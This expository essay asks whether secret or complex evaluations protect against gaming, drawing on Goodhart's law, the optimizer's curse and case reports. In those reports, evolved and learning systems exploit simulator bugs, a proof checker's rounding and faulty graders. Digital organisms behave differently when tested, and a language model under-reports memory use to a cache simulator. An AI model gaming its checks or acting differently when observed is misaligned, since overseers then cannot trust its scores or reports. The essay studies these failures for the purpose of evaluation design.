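# Whether an evaluation too opaque to model is protected from gaming

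## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Much of engineering, and nearly all of machine learning, works by scoring candidate solutions and keeping the ones that score well. Sometimes a candidate scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that copies, varies and selects candidates over many generations, to design control software for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) traces them to an arithmetic fault in the simulator. The software braked with so much force that the number no longer fitted in memory and rolled over to zero, which was scored as no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

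The algorithm received scores but no information about how the simulator worked. Cases like this raise the question of whether a process has to understand its evaluation to exploit it. If it does, people can protect an evaluation by keeping it secret or by making it too complicated to predict. If it does not, secrecy and complexity may protect much less than they appear to.

An *optimizer* is any process that produces candidates and keeps or reinforces those that score well, whether or not it reasons. Examples include Feldt's algorithm, the training of a language model, and a salesman working towards a bonus. The *evaluation function* turns a candidate into a score, and can be anything that does so, such as a formula, a simulator, a suite of tests, a trained neural network or a human judge. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly.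 *Gaming* (or exploiting) an evaluation means raising the score without the quality that the score was meant to measure, and it doesn't require intent. Economists tend to define the word more narrowly. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) uses it for what an agent does to an incentive scheme out of self-interest, which excludes Feldt's braking software.

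Optimizers also differ in the information they use. *Blind search* uses only the scores of its candidates. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play Atari video games this way. Their program added random noise to a network's parameters, of which there were about 1.7 million, to make 798 variants. It let each variant play, ranked them by game score, moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50, and repeated the process. The search never used the game's code or any explanation of why one variant had outscored another. *Modelling the evaluator* means forming beliefs about what the evaluation checks and choosing actions based on those beliefs, as a student does after working out what the examiner likes. Both can occur when a language model is trained, because training adjusts the model according to its scores, while the model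 itself may be able to reason about the grader.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, a later paraphrase that Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits to Strathern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the mechanism as amplification, in which optimization enlarges a slight difference between what people say they want and what they really want.

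In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. When very large gaps are not especially rare, optimizing the measure can be worse for the goal than not optimizing it.

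*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail under optimization pressure. The differences between them matter a good deal for whether gaming a measure requires understanding it.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest. Whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it: a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets very tall players and misses better ones. In the simplest model the measure M is the goal G plus random noise,

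M = G + noise.

If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a candidate who scores 10 points above average will be, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal, and the other 5 points are luck. Anyone who knows the two spreads can correct for this, and the top scorer is still the best bet, so *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as apparently the easiest to beat. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that it belongs under Goodhart's law, since the law suggests that something goes unexpectedly wrong and this is just irreducible error. Manheim and Garrabrant nonetheless call it the most fundamental of the four variants, because it affects every inexact measure.

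*Extremal* Goodhart happens when selection pushes candidates beyond the range where anyone has checked the measure. A wind gauge may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage to expect. Feldt's simulator failed similarly. It handled forces of ordinary size but broke down on forces too large to store.

In *causal* Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and the action breaks the link to the goal. In an example from Manheim, pupils who sit near the front of a class tend to get better grades, but the relationship will probably disappear if a teacher moves the weakest pupils there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case from language models. Suppose long answers are often good because informative answers tend to be long. A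 reward model, a network trained to stand in for human ratings, may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with different goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, the colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

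Of the four, only the adversarial variant needs anyone who reasons about the metric. Regressional and extremal failures need selection pressure and nothing else, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one source of it. Causal failures do need an intervention, but these come about through a mistaken picture of cause and effect or a plain lack of foresight; the teacher who rearranges the class is not trying to beat anything. In the adversarial variant, by contrast, knowledge is part of the definition: the agent acts "knowing" what the regulator will select on. (Even here the line is a little blurred. In one subtype the regulator pays the agent according to the metric, and the agent's own pursuit of the payment sets off a regressional or extremal failure, which might take no more than responding to a reward.)

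In the classroom example, suppose the teacher announces that part of the grade will depend on where pupils sit. Pupils will scramble for the front row, and the grades will measure learning less well than before. Keeping the rule secret would prevent the scramble, but it would not solve the first problem, in which the teacher moved the pupils and they had no rule to exploit.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same distinction for language models. The paper says that its measurements were unlikely to include adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that its results may stop holding once models can.

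### What "opaque" can mean

People call an evaluation opaque for at least three reasons, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

The evaluator may be withholding the rule or the data. This is a *secret evaluation*, and it can be a simple one. A school exam is secret until the morning pupils sit it. A firm can keep its bonus formula secret while paying bonuses every month, so staff never see the rule but regularly see its results.

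An evaluation can also be opaque because its function is too complicated for anyone to predict or write down in full. Such a *complex evaluation* can be fully open. An editor may talk freely about her taste and still be unable to state it as a rule, and a developer can publish every parameter of a neural network without anyone being able to say how it will score the next input. Unlike secrecy, complexity also limits the evaluator, who cannot list the flaws of a function they cannot predict.

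Finally, the optimizer may get no *score feedback*, which means scores that reach it and can influence its next candidates. Developers of AI systems often keep a *held-out test*, a set of data not used in training. If they score a system on it once and the result never influences a later candidate, the test is *single-use*. Even if the test's rule were public and simple, a search would have no score feedback to guide it.

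Keeping an evaluation's rule secret, making the rule complex, and withholding scores ought to protect against different things. Secrecy takes information away from an agent that models the evaluator, and complexity prevents the agent from predicting the evaluator's scores. On the face of it, neither hinders blind search, which only tries candidates and uses the scores they receive. Withholding scores stops blind search, but an agent that reasons may still guess what a grader is likely to check from the wording of the task or from information about other graders. Many evaluations are opaque in one respect and transparent in another. For example, a person rating a chatbot's answers is about as complex an evaluation function as exists, but the chatbot receives large numbers of these ratings in training.

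### The case that opacity protects

Ederer and colleagues trace the belief that hidden criteria keep people honest to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know what their examination would cover, since they would then have to prepare all of it. In 2004 Bevan and Hood applied the idea to English hospitals, which were assessed on published performance indicators. They argued that more randomness in the assessment would put hospitals in the position of students facing an unseen exam, for whom the safest course is to learn the whole syllabus. American law schools illustrate the problem both proposals address. *U.S. News* published the weights behind its ranking, and schools cut full-time enrolment to raise median test scores and invented jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure.

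To find out when opacity works, Ederer and colleagues modelled an employee with two tasks who alone knows which he finds easier. Under a published pay rule, he puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can instead commit to a coin toss between two pay rules, each favouring a different task. Suppose one rule pays 3 per unit of effort on task A and 1 on task B, and the other pays the reverse. Ten units of effort on A alone will earn either 30 or 10, while five units on each will earn 20 under either rule. Both choices average 20, so an employee who dislikes risk and only mildly prefers A will spread his effort. The scheme still exposes him to more risk than a transparent one would, so the employer must pay him higher wages. In the model, opacity is better for the employer only under certain conditions, for instance when the employee's preference between the tasks is weak and his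 dislike of risk is strong.

The mechanism works only because the employee knows a draw is coming and worries about losing it, so he balances his effort. An optimizer that reinforces whatever earns the highest average score is not affected by that risk. In the model, when the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, some transparent scheme always does better than the opaque one. So a result about people with contracts does not carry over to training runs without further argument.

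Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists many defences for metric designers. They can keep the metric secret, or publish its components and randomize their weights. They can also use post hoc specification, which means choosing the metric after everyone has acted, so that nobody could have aimed at it and the evaluator can discount any visible attempts at gaming. Human judgement can help too, since programmers rating a colleague will not reward fast, sloppy code. Other defences are combining several measures and paying people for reaching a standard instead of for getting the highest possible number. Most of these defences have drawbacks. Secret and randomized metrics look unfair, and an evaluator who can pick the metric afterwards can do so corruptly.

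Manheim writes that "If the metric is not known to participants, they cannot game it," reasoning that people who understand the goal but don't know the metric will do best by pursuing the goal. The next sentence is more cautious. The 2018 version describes secrecy as "preventing or at least hindering" manipulation, and the 2023 version describes it only as hindering manipulation. Manheim adds that the goal has to be clear, since people won't study for an exam if they don't know its subject, and that the metric must not be easy to guess. Secrecy can also be useful when the aim is to measure people rather than motivate them, especially if they never need to see the results.

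A contributor to an online forum extended the idea to office staff, proposing that management judge employees by an undisclosed metric so that they would have to work as if they were being judged on the real goal. The firm would offer a prize to the first employee who guessed the metric, and switch to a new one as soon as anyone claimed the prize. Another participant pointed out that without the prize, a manager would tell his subordinates the metric to make himself look good. The prize gives people a reason to report a leak that they would otherwise exploit quietly, provided it is worth more to them than exploiting the leak. But it works only on people who have a guess to submit, and an optimizer that drifted towards the secret metric by trial and error would never have one.

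### Two replies

Critics of the protective view have two replies, and either could be right without the other.

One idea is that selection can exploit a flaw in an evaluation without understanding it. Secret metrics, metrics chosen after the fact and random weights all work by affecting what a participant knows or expects. But a process that varies candidates, scores them and keeps the highest scorers will keep one that hits a flaw by chance. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that evolution has no foresight or intentions, and they report that it often finds a loophole easier to reach than the result the experimenter wanted. A defender of opacity can answer that flaws must be common to be found by chance, and that an evaluation as rich as human judgement may have few of them. Much then depends on whether complexity makes flaws rarer or only harder for the designer to see.

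The other reply is that secrecy doesn't last. Manheim concedes much of this. A secret metric tends to degrade as people receive rewards and infer what earned them, and it is hard to keep secret at all if it must give feedback repeatedly or in real time. He advises using such a metric once and then changing it, as teachers do when they write a new test each year. The forum proposal also replaces its metrics, though participants there worried about where an endless supply of good ones would come from. If every returned score reveals a little of the rule, secrecy only delays gaming. The question is then how many scores an evaluator can return before the secret is worthless, and how that number compares with the number an optimizer needs in order to improve at all.

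## Case reports of evolution and learning agents exploiting bugs

The claim that a search can exploit a flaw without understanding it rests largely on researchers' anecdotes. In a typical one, a researcher runs an evolutionary algorithm, gets a score that looks too good, investigates, and finds that the winning candidate exploited a bug in the simulator. Lehman and colleagues published 32 accounts of surprising results in digital evolution, many of them of this kind, and people who train game-playing agents and theorem provers have reported similar ones. In each case it matters whether anyone knew about the flaw beforehand, because if nobody did, nobody can have built knowledge of it into the search.

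An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random, each stored as a string of bits or numbers. A *fitness function* scores each candidate. High scorers get more copies in the next generation than low scorers, and the algorithm randomly alters the copies by changing a few values or splicing two parents together. It then scores the new generation and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The selection step receives one number per candidate and often uses only the ranking. A candidate may receive other information while it runs (a game-playing network gets the picture on the screen), but this helps it play and does not show how the scoring works.

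### Simulated creatures and evolved programs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures out of jointed blocks, with small neural networks to drive the joints. When he tried to evolve fast swimmers, some of them moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The flaw was in how the simulator handled time. It advanced in small steps by the Euler method, which takes the speeds and forces at the start of a step and treats them as constant until the end. For slow movements the error is tiny. For a weight bobbing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

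1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of the step and ω the rate of oscillation. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains a hundredth of one per cent per step. If it vibrates ten times faster it gains 1 per cent, enough to double its energy in about 70 steps. A creature that happened to twitch a little faster than its parents would therefore have swum a little faster, and selection needed nothing else to go on. The weakness of the Euler method is textbook material, so Sims could have known of the flaw, but Lehman and colleagues count the exploit among the surprises. He repaired the simulator, and the creatures went on to evolve ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

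Later work by Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem, but here the creatures in effect made their own evaluation less accurate. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved that had only a few cells. During the long steps their undersides sank into the ground, and the physics engine pushed them out with a force that carried them along.

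In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network that an evolutionary algorithm had produced. It gave its moves as coordinates, which could be enormous, and networks that opened with a very distant move often won. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. (A square board a million cells wide has a trillion cells.) The algorithm selected networks using only their wins, and people worked out afterwards why the distant moves succeeded.

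An experiment on automatic program repair scored candidate programs by comparing their output with the correct output, which the experimenters kept in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still plainly broken got perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted the files, and with the files missing, the test gave every candidate full marks. The exploit did not depend on reading the answers, so keeping them secret by encrypting them would not have prevented it.

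In another case from Lehman and colleagues, digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria was studying these small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment, but rates still rose because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the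 test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

The organisms' behaviour was a response to certain inputs, and it persisted because mutants without it did not survive. In a person, the same behaviour would look like hiding something from an examiner. Making the test unpredictable helped but did not stop the exploitation, because an organism that varied its behaviour at random could still pass often enough.

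### Circuits that used the room they were in

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) ran an evolutionary search on a physical chip instead of a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or other outside component for timing. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude faster than the signals vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

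The search kept a population of 50 bit strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored highest only because of measurement noise. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

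Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values to see which ones affected performance. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them severely degraded performance. Thompson thought that such cells were probably affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Engineers design digital circuits under rules that keep such effects from mattering, but the search did not enforce those rules.

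Thompson's evolved circuit was somewhat less fragile than retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab and exploited peculiarities of the particular chip. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10°C range the chip had experienced during the experiment, and made brief errors when he heated or cooled the chip beyond that range. When he moved the population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

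The circuit separated the two tones as Thompson wanted, so strictly speaking it did not game anything. The case is evidence that a search can build on physical effects that neither the search nor the experimenter has represented. A smaller incident in the same paper does count as gaming. Under an uncalibrated version of the scoring formula, circuits that merely connected the input to the output earned points because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The search could not get past these useless circuits until Thompson added two constants that reduced their score to zero.

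The radio that Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe came out of an attempt to evolve an oscillator. Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and searched for a wiring that would oscillate at 25 kHz without capacitors. For circuits whose output frequency f was above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (lowest f ÷ highest f) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|),

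where a is the size of the output signal and k is a constant. The second term rewards a steady frequency close to the target. The first rewards any strong output, including amplified noise. Layzell knew this. He had tried rewarding oscillation alone and got nowhere, since a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so he paid for amplitude to get the search started. He had also thought about interference. Mains electricity in Britain hums at 50 Hz, and he set the 60 Hz threshold to keep the equipment from mistaking the hum for an oscillation.

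Some circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The evaluation sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Layzell had knowingly rewarded amplifiers and had blocked the one outside signal he expected, but the search found a different one.

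Ten of the 20 runs did produce oscillators within 1 per cent of the target, but some of these stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and failed when Layzell unplugged it.

### Game players and a theorem prover

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained an evolution strategy using only game scores, and it found two strange ways to play Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. In one, the player stops trying to complete the level and jumps off the pyramid whenever an enemy is close enough to follow. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life but gains enough points from the enemy's death to earn another, and can repeat this indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues instead describe this as an already known bug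 in which the game fails to count the player's death.

The other exploit was new. The player finishes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the second level, the cubes blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why it happened.

Their results also give a rare hint of how often a search finds such a bug. They trained three networks with the same settings for five hours each. In testing, these averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points, which suggests only one had found the bug. After an hour of training, no run had averaged more than 8,000. None of the three five-hour runs of a rival evolution strategy reached 13,000. Even the successful network did not trigger the bug reliably, scoring low in 22 of its 30 test games.

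In "AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game", BBC News reported that no human player was thought to have found the tricks. It also quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, as saying that the behaviour didn't look right. But Davis didn't know the code of the version the researchers used, and he doubted that the arcade version would do the same. His surprise is therefore weaker evidence than Lehman and colleagues suggest when they write that even the game's original developers were unaware of the bug.

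OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded actions more likely. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes the game, in which a team of hiders tried to stay out of sight of a team of seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. Neither team was rewarded directly for using objects. After about 25 million games the hiders were building shelters from objects, and after another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Later the seekers began to "surf" to the hiders' shelter by climbing onto a box and riding it.

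Surfing was possible because the agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this while standing on a box and holding it. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several other exploits from OpenAI's account. Hiders exploited the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, since nothing penalized them for leaving the play area. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and fort-building but not surfing. OpenAI wrote that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported." As with Thompson's circuit, it is debatable whether surfing is gaming, because a seeker on a box does find the hiders. But surfing exploits a flaw in the simulated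 physics that nobody at OpenAI had pointed the agents to.

A learning agent can exploit a bug even when a computer checks every step of its proofs. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) describes a neural network trained to prove statements by choosing from a list of permitted rules. In one test environment, called Equations, the checker accepted simple numerical facts without proof so that the prover would not waste effort on them. Early versions checked these facts with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. By exploiting the rounding, the prover reached 100 per cent accuracy and could prove anything, including that 2 = 3.

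To prove that 2 = 3, the prover used a rule that two numbers are equal if their exponentials are equal. Applying the rule twice reduces the problem to whether e^(e²), about 1,600, equals e^(e³), about 530 million. The prover then negated both numbers and applied the rule once more, so the checker had to compare e^(−1,600) with e^(−530,000,000). The first is roughly 10^(−703). Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below 10^(−323), so the computer rounded both numbers to zero, found them equal, and accepted the proof.

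A second false proof did the opposite, making a rounding error bigger. The cosine of π/2 is exactly zero, but the computer gave it as about 6 × 10^(−17), which the checker treated as zero. Taking the square root three times raises this number to about 0.009, which the checker accepted as different from zero. The prover then used the rule that a number isn't zero if its square root isn't zero to work back to cos(π/2) ≠ 0, and so to 0 ≠ 0. It could then prove any two expressions equal, since multiplying both by zero makes them the same, and the checker would now allow it to divide by zero.

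Lample and colleagues had chosen to allow approximations, but did not realize that this made false proofs possible until the prover exploited it. The system learned from its own earlier proof searches, so a false proof that passed the check could become a training example. They fixed the problem by limiting automatic checks to rational numbers, which a computer can compare exactly. The prover's search was better informed than that of Sims' algorithm, because it had learned which rules tend to lead to proofs. But it still only had to find a sequence of rules that the check accepted, which it could do without any notion of rounding.

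### When a language model proposes the changes

More recent systems replace random mutation with a language model. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of computer programs, scores them, and gives some of the better ones to a language model to rewrite. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system sometimes found a loophole in the set-up instead of a real solution. One source of loopholes was checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Another source was relying on answers from cheap language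 models, which were unreliable.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) give a more detailed example in *VULCAN*, first posted in December 2025. They asked Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to write rules for managing a cache, a small fast store that has to discard old items to make room for new ones. A simulator scored each rule by how often the cache already held what a program requested. Rules may keep notes on each item, such as when a program last used it, and the simulator relied on each rule to report how much space its notes took up. Several rules, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. With a million items in the cache, that would hide up to 24 megabytes, and the simulator would let the cache hold more than it should. According to an appendix, all fifty rules from the search under-reported the space they used.

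Neither search was fully blind. AlphaEvolve's language model can read the programs it changes, and it also receives advice from the user, which matters a good deal. In one problem, about the smallest sets with a certain geometric property, AlphaEvolve at first found only rather large sets. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that smaller sets of a particular size were possible, without explaining how to build them, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size. A blind search could not have used this information. In the cache experiment, the prompt described the simulator and its interfaces, so the model had the information needed to reason about how the simulator counted memory. An exploit by such a system therefore isn't evidence that understanding is unnecessary.

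The under-reporting isn't evidence of understanding either. The language model may have got the number wrong in an early rule. Each round's prompt included high-scoring earlier rules, so a mistake that raised the score would have had a good chance of spreading, as a lucky mutation does. The researchers call the under-reporting reward hacking, but also describe it as a bug. They repeated the experiment with a more capable agent that could search the simulator's code and run its own tests. Its ten rules did not use the memory loophole, although several broke other requirements, for example by overwriting data they were only supposed to read. So in this small comparison, only the system with less access to the evaluator used the loophole.

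### The limits of anecdotal evidence

If the claim is that an optimizer has to understand an evaluation in order to exploit it, one good counterexample is enough to refute it, and there are several. The new Atari bug, the distant tic-tac-toe moves and the evolved radio all came from searches that had only scores to go on, and in each case the experimenters had to work out afterwards what had happened. (In the Atari case they never did.)

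The cases are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and chose a "greatest hits" collection from them. They did not ask for runs in which the search missed an existing flaw, and few researchers could have supplied any, because they usually don't know about a flaw that no search has found. The collection is also biased in the other direction, because Lehman and colleagues say that most such results are never published. Researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug and start again. The true rate could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

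Researchers also tend to notice an exploit when the score is absurd. Feldt became suspicious because his scores were near-perfect, and a theorem prover that can prove everything is obviously broken. An exploit that adds a few per cent to a score would look like ordinary progress. Dwivedula and colleagues found the under-reported memory only by inspecting the code by hand. The best rule still beat a standard baseline after they corrected the under-reporting, so the exploit was mixed in with a real improvement, which made it harder to spot.

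There is some evidence that searches can miss both bugs and useful strategies. Two of the three long Atari runs apparently missed the million-point bug. In a submarine game in the same study, most runs settled on diving to the sea bed and shooting from there until the oxygen ran out. They didn't learn to come up for air, although the same kind of search found a bug unknown to the researchers. Blind search seems to do best when each small improvement raises the score a little. Thompson's early attempts failed when his evaluation checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and Layzell needed to reward amplitude because oscillation alone was too rare to find by chance. A flaw that gives no reward until a candidate exploits it exactly right may be fairly safe from blind search, even if it would be obvious to someone who read the code.

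Most of the evaluations were also simple. A physics simulator, an arcade game and a proof checker are opaque to the optimizer, but their designers can read the code, and they could usually explain and repair an exploit once they had seen it. The physical circuits come closest to an exception. Thompson points out that designing such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. When Bird and Layzell simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulations did not oscillate. This complexity did not protect the evaluations, and it gave the search more physical effects to exploit. But only the circuits' surroundings were complex, and the scoring formulas were simple, so these cases don't show whether complex evaluations, such as human judges and trained neural networks, are harder to exploit.

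Only the researchers' time and computers limited how many scores the searches could collect. Thompson's search used about 250,000 evaluations, and the hide-and-seek agents had played some 100 million games before the seekers were using ramps. The language model that wrote the cache rules needed at most fifty rounds. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that a limit on the number of scores would hinder a blind search far more than one that starts with some knowledge of the evaluator.

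## Why selection can exploit a flaw it does not represent

The case reports show that a search can exploit a flaw using only scores. A very simple optimizer, which generates candidates at random, scores them and keeps the highest scorer, illustrates why. It will end up with an exploit if it comes across one that outscores the candidates that do the task properly. It can produce the exploit outright or reach it through changes that each raise the score. The program doesn't need to represent the flaw, because the evaluation function gives the exploit a higher score and the program keeps whatever scores highest.

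Training a language model works in a similar way. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a question, a grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a simplified version of this process behaves like natural selection. Biologists describe natural selection with the replicator equation,

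rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − average f),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that take approach i and fᵢ is how well that approach scores. An approach spreads if it scores above average, whatever the reason. But an approach that the model never takes has a share of zero, and its share stays at zero.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty graders, and the prompts did not mention the faults. One grader rejected every answer that an automatic detector classed as English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese. Another, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words, which for some reason got its answers past the detector. OLMo's trick is more like what trial and error turns up, since a person who had worked out the rule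 would probably have switched languages, as Qwen did.

Flaws are also hard to avoid. A proxy is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022: if the optimizer can choose from a continuous range of behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every behaviour exactly as the goal does and those that give every behaviour the same score. With a finite list of behaviours, an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists under mild conditions, but the theorem doesn't identify it. So for most evaluations the practical question is whether a search will come across the flaws.

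### The optimizer's curse

Selection can exploit an evaluation's errors even when the evaluation has no bug. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if her estimates are unbiased, meaning that the error in each averages zero, she should expect the option she picks to be worth less than she estimated, because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one she overestimated.

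The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes one line. Write V for an option's estimated value and μ for its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(a) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second holds because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The error on the right averages zero because b is the best option regardless of the estimates. The error on the left, which is the decision maker's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

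With three equally good options and independent, normally distributed errors, the disappointment averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With ten options, it averages 1.54. It is smaller if one option is clearly better than the rest or if the errors are shared. An examiner's unpredictable likes and dislikes change who comes top, but giving everybody five marks too many does not.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates sceptically and combining each with a prior expectation of what such options are usually worth. This removes the disappointment if the prior is right, though Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the probabilities.

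Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, combined this result with Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in the field, describes the combination. Optimizing a proxy tends to select options whose proxy value is higher than their true value, even if the optimization gives no weight to the difference. The effect is strongest where the proxy is least reliable. In the article's example, five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

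The same thing happens when a search moves by small steps instead of comparing a list, because it follows any slope that errors create. This counts against the idea that complexity protects an evaluation from gaming. If a neural network judges most inputs accurately and a few kinds very badly, selection will favour the kinds it judges badly, even if nobody knows which ones they are. Arbital adds that a larger search makes the problem worse, but acknowledges that nobody had yet given a convincing account of exactly when the curse applies.

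### Mild errors and extreme ones

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the harm from selection depends on how rare very large errors are. In the simple model of regressional Goodhart, a candidate's score is its quality plus an independent error. If both come from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. As before, half of this is quality and half is error, about 2.3 each. Searching more candidates improves quality, since the best of a million scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is quality.

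Now suppose quality is distributed as before, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. One candidate in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error has an even chance of exceeding 38, while the highest quality is still only about 3. The winner is nearly always a candidate with a huge error, and its quality averages about 0.1, hardly better than a random pick. More searching makes the choice worse here, and with a million candidates the winner's quality averages about 0.003.

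Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They call an error X heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Suppose the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score needed for selection rises, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is instead light enough, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit.

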